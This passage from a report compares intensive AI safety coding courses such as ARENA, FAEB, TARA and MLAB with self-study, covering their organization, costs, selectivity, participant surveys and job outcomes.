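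Sharing the machines was awkward. Participants put their names in a spreadsheet when they started using a machine and had to remember to delete their names when they finished. With more time, the organizers would have written a script to show which machines were in use.

Vili was available for three to four hours a day in Gather Town, an online office where people can call each other over to their desks. Participants also got a lot of help from language models. Some got lost in the longer exercises, so Vili wrote a guide explaining the purpose of each part and common mistakes to avoid.

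After each five-day chapter, the organizers set aside a sixth day for catching up and discussing two short readings on AI safety. Participants liked the readings a lot but had mixed opinions of the discussions. Vili had written detailed instructions, but nobody had time to lead the groups.

The organizers also expanded an ARENA exercise on threat modeling, which means working out how a system could cause harm. Participants wrote a story in which AI causes a disaster, revised it after others commented on it, and identified actions that could have helped. They then chose up to three properties of the model that would have been worth testing. ARENA allows 40 to 60 minutes for its version, and FAEB's took two hours. Participants liked the exercise, although some wanted to discuss the stories aloud instead of commenting in a shared document.

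For the last week, the organizers borrowed a modern computer classroom at Aalto University. Participants worked on projects from Monday to Friday and gave ten-minute presentations at the end. Vili had encouraged them to form groups, but only three pairs formed. Some who worked alone said afterward they would have preferred company.

### What went wrong at FAEB

The organizers encouraged pair programming and offered to match partners, but participants worked together only a few times. Some were in time zones 16 hours apart, and they moved through the exercises at different speeds. They also barely knew each other, because the organizers planned no regular social events after the opening session. The organizers had assumed that nobody would want more screen time after eight hours of study. Participants later asked for regular coffee chats, which started about halfway through but soon died out.

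TARA avoided most of these problems by bringing people in the same city together to work on the same material on the same day. ARENA also adjusts its pairs during the course, using an algorithm that matches participants with people they work well with, based on daily feedback forms. A remote organizer could borrow this method, but it would help little unless participants were awake at the same time.

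The worst technical failure came during the project week. FAEB's funding wasn't immediately available, so Vili paid for the machines himself, adding small amounts to the account every few days. He hadn't noticed that RunPod offered automatic billing. On the third day he added too little, and the money ran out just before the fourth. Several participants lost overnight runs and some data, most of which they recovered by renting extra machines and running jobs in parallel.

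Unclear duties caused less visible problems throughout the course. Dmitrii was meant to handle operations, but Vili invited some of the speakers because he knew them. They worked together even on small tasks, such as choosing questions for feedback forms. Neither kept a proper list of jobs, and Gather Town made it so easy to call each other over that they held constant unplanned meetings. They forgot to remind two speakers the day before their talks. Both speakers forgot, and one talk had to move to another day.

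Vili's conversations with individual participants worked better. He found several of them very stressed, and they relaxed noticeably after a short chat. Sometimes he reduced their workload so that they wouldn't quit. A weekly survey would have helped him find problems earlier, but the organizers only introduced one halfway through.

### FAEB's costs and results

EA Finland's grant barely covered computing for ten people and a week of shared accommodation. The Finnish Center for Safe AI (Tutke) found enough money for three more places. A grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy arrived just before the project week and paid for meals, some travel and small salaries for the two organizers. Vili and Dmitrii give the main costs as follows:

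| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accommodation | €3,500 |
| Meals and snacks | €3,000 |
| Computing and paid access to language models | €2,000 |
| Coding test, party and other small expenses | €800 |

These add up to €9,300, or €775 for each of the 12 participants. The total leaves out travel support and salaries, and the expenses don't include the classroom. It also doesn't reflect how much the organizers worked on top of their studies. They admit that Vili would have pulled out if he had understood the workload at the start. Another group should budget for far more staff time, even if it can get free rooms.

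FAEB beat both targets, with an average participant rating of 9 out of 10 and a dropout rate of 8%, which would be one of the 13 people who accepted places. Participants also rated their own skills higher on every measure. About half of the 12 participants were working in AI safety, some part-time, when the organizers wrote their account. But the organizers had chosen people who seemed likely to contribute to the field soon, so some would probably have found such work anyway. A survey on whether participants were putting more time into AI safety was still to come.

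### The Aalto bootcamp, before MLAB's files were public

Three years earlier, a student group at the same university had tried something similar without a published curriculum. The organizer had wanted to attend MLAB but couldn't because of visa problems, so they decided to recreate it in Finland. Their version ran from 16 to 26 August 2022, overlapping with Redwood's second MLAB.

*ML Summer Bootcamp Reflection*, the organizer's account, credits MLAB with inspiring the intensive format of nine days at about seven hours each. But the group used its own guide as the curriculum, and participants could choose what to work on. They taught each other, at first because the group couldn't afford teachers.

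The organizer accepted nine people, of whom eight attended and five finished. Only two arrived on time on the first morning. For the first few days most people worked on similar topics, and their discussions, especially of backpropagation, were among the best parts of the course. By the fifth day, the organizer could see their topics diverging. One participant wrote afterward that, because people were mostly doing different things, "it wasn't much different from just learning by myself". Another found the later conversations too advanced to follow. On each of the first two days, participants suggested pair programming, but the organizer wasn't sure how to run it and never tried.

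A shared set of exercises might have kept the group together for longer. But the two courses were small and differed in too many other ways to show how much open materials helped. FAEB's organizers interviewed and tested applicants, offered a part-time track, and had a teacher who knew the exercises from ARENA. Its participants also had much better language models to help them than were available in August 2022. They mostly worked alone, even though they all had ARENA's exercises. The Aalto organizer liked letting people follow their own interests, and might have done so even with MLAB's files.

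## Studying alone compared with joining a selected, supported cohort

### Ways to study ARENA without a course

FAEB's participants mostly worked alone, but they had a teacher, rented machines and a fixed end date. Someone who finds ARENA's exercises online starts with only the web pages, notebooks and solutions.

People studying independently can get help from a Slack group, which ARENA (2025) was still promoting in the call for its seventh iteration. By 2023, ARENA had also added support for study groups and a series of monthly interpretability problems. Some learners find study partners themselves. One learner's personal page, titled *ARENA*, describes joining a study group to cover the material and lists papers and lectures from elsewhere to go with it.

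*ARENA in 12 weeks*, an unsigned online guide, adds a schedule. Each week, learners read an explanation of the main ideas and then do a core set of ARENA exercises. Harder exercises are optional. Learners train a network to recognize handwritten digits in week 1, build a transformer in week 2 and test the indirect object circuit in week 5. Everything runs in Google Colab. Learners need only basic Python and high-school mathematics to start, and the guide teaches derivatives and matrix multiplication when they come up.

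The guide leaves out much of the fundamentals chapter and some later exercise sets to fit into twelve weeks. Its last three weeks, on agents, misaligned behavior and reasoning models, are unfinished. People with jobs may also need more than twelve weeks. At TARA, which spent a week on each day of ARENA material, participants studied for almost three and a half hours outside their Saturday session.

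### How many people use the files

ARENA's figures for September 2023 were over 300 Slack members and over 2,800 unique visitors to its site. These show interest in the exercises but not how many people finished any, since a visitor may have glanced at only one page. Better evidence of use comes from a research cohort that Neel Nanda was mentoring at MATS. McDougall and O'Rourke reported that 6 of its 15 participants ranked ARENA among the three resources that had helped them most. But those six had a mentor and colleagues, so they weren't studying alone in the usual sense.

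ARENA's reports on its 2025 and 2026 iterations include no newer figures for visitors or Slack members. Kaieda's count of 777 forks in August 2026 is more recent, but forks are a poor measure of how many people study the materials, because making one takes a few clicks and many learners never need one.

### How selective the courses are

ARENA received 571 applications for its mid-2026 course and selected 35 people. The remaining applicants, more than 530, could study the material only on their own or on another course. The table compares these figures with those for other courses, using the number of offers where organizers reported it and the number of places otherwise.

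| Course | Applicants | Offers or places | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, January 2022 | About 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Cambridge camp, January 2023 | 125 | 20 | 16% |
| TARA, March 2025 | 46 | 21 | 46% |
| ARENA, April 2025 | About 350 | 33 | 9% |
| FAEB, June 2025 | About 80 | 13 | 16% |
| ARENA, September 2025 | About 280 | 31 | 11% |
| ARENA, January 2026 | About 370 | 34 | 9% |
| ARENA, May 2026 | 571 | 35 | 6% |

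ARENA's summary of the May 2026 course gives 30 offers instead of 35, which would make the rate 5%. 35 is more likely to be right, because 27 people started and eight others who were selected couldn't attend. In January 2026, ARENA also admitted four people from earlier rounds, who aren't in the table.

A low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a course chose better people, because the courses drew on different applicants. ARENA advertises mainly to people who already know something about AI safety, while TARA needed applicants who could get to Sydney or Melbourne every Saturday. TARA relied on written applications to select participants, and ARENA adds a coding test and an interview.

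FAEB's organizers cut their 80 applicants to 25, then tested and interviewed those who remained. Vili and Dmitrii explain that the organizers asked candidates how the course would help them and what they would do if they didn't get in. The second question is sensible for any organizer with few places, since someone with an equally good alternative gains little from being admitted.

### What participants get besides the exercises

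ARENA pays for its participants' travel, housing and meals but doesn't give them a stipend. They have a lecture each morning, program with a partner and can call a TA through Slack. Researchers give talks, and former participants who now work in AI safety offer one-to-one conversations.

About ten of the 26 participants in mid-2026 criticized the lectures, usually for being rushed, while a similar number praised them. Participants disagreed most about pair programming, although many considered it the best format for the material. They commented most warmly on the TAs, and several praised the TAs' patience.

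ARENA's surveys show that participants value the people they meet almost as much as the skills they gain. In the exit survey for the second iteration, all 16 respondents agreed that they had gained practical skills for their ideal job, 14 of them strongly. Fifteen agreed that they had more valuable connections in the field, 13 strongly. Only 12 felt more confident that they were a good fit for the field, while three were neutral and one disagreed.

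Later surveys asked participants an open question about the most valuable thing they had gained. In mid-2026, 18 of the 26 respondents mentioned skills or knowledge and 12 mentioned personal connections. In autumn 2025, ARENA found that 14 of 26 respondents mentioned connections, 13 confidence and 11 skills. A participant in ARENA's spring 2025 course said they could have gone through the online material alone "with much more effort", but they valued the connections and discussions most.

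Several participants also doubted they would have kept going by themselves. One in mid-2026 said they could have learned almost as fast on their own, but that ARENA had provided "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen". Another had tried the exercises at home before the spring 2025 course and was losing momentum after a week.

*Widening AI safety's talent pipeline* reports that TARA's 19 finishers estimated, on average, a 41.8% chance that they would have completed ARENA's curriculum independently. Nine of them put the chance at 30% or lower. These are guesses by people who had just finished a course, and they exclude the two who dropped out. Still, if motivation is the main obstacle, a weekly study group with a fixed end date could help at very little cost.

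### How much faster people learn in a cohort

After each recent iteration, ARENA has asked participants how many weeks they would have needed to reach the same level alone. Each row covers material that the course teaches in one week.

| Material | Spring 2025 | Autumn 2025 | Early 2026 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentals | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Transformers and interpretability | 3.1 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
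| Reinforcement learning | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Evaluations | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total weeks alone | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Participants therefore thought they had learned about 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast as they would have alone. The total excludes the project week, so the right comparison is with the four weeks of teaching, not the full five-week course.

The differences between subjects are probably more useful than the totals. All four groups thought evaluations would take little longer alone, and ARENA acknowledged in 2025 that participants felt most able to complete this section by themselves. A local organizer who can afford a TA for only part of a course should probably hire one for interpretability and reinforcement learning.

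A higher estimate comes from the January 2023 camp in Cambridge. Richard Ren, an undergraduate who took part, thought his time there was at least three to five times as productive as focused study alone. hannah quoted him in a post recruiting for the next camp, so he is unlikely to have been chosen at random. The same post reports that 94% of participants found the camp more valuable than what they would otherwise have done, and 71% found it much more valuable. It doesn't give the number of respondents, but the percentages would fit 16 and 12 out of 17.

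### Jobs and costs

The first MLAB was a good source of employees for Redwood, which hired three participants and three TAs and made an offer to a fourth participant, who turned it down. Buck and Nadeau noted that about two-thirds of the 28 participants were students who couldn't start work immediately, so Redwood made offers to four of the perhaps nine who were available. But Redwood had spent weeks watching these people program, so the bootcamp may have helped it recognize good candidates as much as it improved them. The three TAs it hired were also there to teach rather than to learn.

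ARENA surveys its participants on the last day of the course. The numbers below show how many had a full-time job in AI safety starting within four months, and how many hiring processes had come about through the course.

| Iteration | Participants | Confirmed jobs | Hiring processes credited to ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 28 | 8, most arranged before the course | Not reported |
| Autumn 2025 | 27 | 4 | At least 2 |
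| Early 2026 | 29 | None reported | 1 |
| Mid-2026 | 26 | 6, all arranged before the course | 2 |

The confirmed jobs are weak evidence of ARENA's effect, because most of the people who had them would have had them anyway. The last column is more informative. The 82 participants in the three iterations with a figure in that column traced at least five hiring processes to the course. One more person, in autumn 2025, had found a part-time role through it.

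The real effect could be larger, since few people get a job during the five weeks of a full-time course. Many participants were still applying, including 14 of the 29 in early 2026, by ARENA's count. After the second iteration, McDougall and O'Rourke planned to contact participants again in about six months, and expected that undergraduates might not have jobs for a year or two. Outsiders would learn more from later follow-ups like this than from another survey on the last day.

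TARA reported that three participants had found part-time AI safety roles through their project experience, and that a fourth had an offer from a research program. This is a good result for a course held on Saturdays, though it is based on the organizers' own account.

ARENA's 2025 and 2026 reports give no cost per participant. McDougall and O'Rourke described the second iteration as quite expensive, and thought they could keep most of its value on a much tighter budget. ARENA must spend well over the roughly €775 per participant that FAEB spent, since it houses and feeds people in London for up to five weeks.

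If each of TARA's 19 finishers had a 41.8% chance of finishing alone, about eight would have done so without the course. TARA would then have produced 11 extra finishers for A$18,880, or roughly A$1,700 each. The true cost was probably higher, because the organizers were volunteers and the 41.8% was participants' estimate of their chance of completing all of ARENA, while TARA left out reinforcement learning. Adding a student would have cost only about A$382 until TARA needed a second TA, so larger groups should cost less per person.

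### Why the comparison is weak

ARENA selects participants partly because they seem likely to work in AI safety, so many of them probably will. Eight of the 26 participants in mid-2026 were already doing AI safety work or fellowships when they arrived, and 12 held or were pursuing doctorates. Comparing their careers with those of everyone who downloads the materials would make the course look far more effective than it is.

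The estimates of learning speed avoid part of this problem, because each participant compares learning in the program with how fast they would learn alone. But they are imagining studying alone, usually without having tried it for long, and they are answering a survey from organizers who have just given them a free and mostly enjoyable month. The answers also apply only to people who can pass ARENA's tests. A less experienced programmer might gain more from having a TA nearby, or might fall behind.

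Participants' ratings of their own skill before and after the course can misstate how much they improved, and organizers can't use them to tell which cohort knew more. Some participants in autumn 2025 said they had discovered during the course how much they didn't know, so their first ratings had been too high and their improvement looked too small. ARENA then began asking participants to judge their earlier ratings. In early 2026, about equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low or accurately. By mid-2026, most thought they had been accurate, though a significant minority thought they had rated themselves too low. The mid-2026 cohort came from ARENA's most competitive round, but its initial ratings were lower than the previous cohort's in reinforcement learning and evaluations, and the same in interpretability.

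A little evidence comes from outside judges. Teams of participants and TAs from the January 2023 Cambridge camp took first and second place in an interpretability hackathon run by the research organization Apart Research. This is encouraging, but the camp had selected its participants too, and the TAs already had strong skills.

ARENA could get better evidence from the applicants it already has. It could fill its last few places by lottery among people it considers equally suitable, then give everyone in the lottery the same coding exercises several months later. Comparing people just above and below the admission line would give weaker evidence but wouldn't require changing the admissions process. In either case, job outcomes would be harder to interpret than test results. ARENA has given participants a certificate for LinkedIn since 2025, and an employer might respond to the name of a selective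 course as well as to anything the participant learned there.

### How cohorts and public files affect each other

McDougall and O'Rourke argued in 2023 that teaching in person was one of the fastest ways to get feedback on the exercises. A confusing instruction holds up several pairs on the same morning, and the TAs can see where they are stuck. The corrections also help everyone who uses the files later.

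They also thought the public files probably made the in-person course slightly less valuable relative to the online resources, though not necessarily in absolute terms. As the exercises improve, people can learn more without traveling to London. If the improvements also help those who do travel, the course can keep getting better while its advantage over solo study shrinks.

After both of its 2025 courses, ARENA said its limited resources would do more good supporting outside programs and independent learners than making marginal improvements to its in-person courses. Its plans after the spring course included recorded lectures, walkthroughs of key exercises and guidebooks for TAs elsewhere. After the autumn course, it wanted to write material for a broader audience than the people it would admit. The website it launched in 2026 was part of this effort.

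But after the mid-2026 course, ARENA cited the structure and motivation that participants get in person as a key reason to expand its in-person programs. Both aims make sense if people studying alone and people in a cohort need different things. Recorded lectures can replace some of the teaching, but they don't provide the structure that keeps people attending.

Testing exercises on a selected cohort can miss badly explained steps. A participant at ARENA can ask a TA about such a step and move on within minutes, while someone studying alone may give up there. The organizers will learn of the problem only if someone records the question. The cohort also includes few beginners. ARENA plans to collect feedback from other groups teaching its material, which would help, particularly if those groups admit people with less experience.

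### What language models change for people studying alone

FAEB's participants were spread across so many time zones that Vili often couldn't be online when they needed help. He and Dmitrii were relieved that language models had become good enough by summer 2025 to help them significantly. This is the organizers' impression, and they didn't measure how much faster participants worked or whether the help kept anyone from quitting.

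ARENA participants' estimates of the time they would need are a weak check on whether language models have made it much easier to learn alone. If language models had done so, the estimates should have fallen between spring 2025 and mid-2026, but the total hardly changed, from 9.3 weeks to 9.6. The estimate for interpretability fell, but the one for reinforcement learning rose. The cohorts and exercises also changed over that period, and ARENA's question didn't mention AI help, so some participants may have imagined studying without it.

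Language models can most easily replace a TA in explaining concepts and finding bugs. This help is available at any hour, which matters most to people far from a course. Language models are less able to introduce a learner to future colleagues, and they are easier to ignore than a partner at the next desk. Their help may therefore make less difference than its quality suggests for people who mainly struggle to stay motivated.

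Neither FAEB nor ARENA has published completion rates for people studying alone, with or without AI. ARENA plans to add user accounts and progress trackers to its new site, which could show where learners stop. If ARENA also asked learners how they use language models, it could start to compare those who finish with those who don't.
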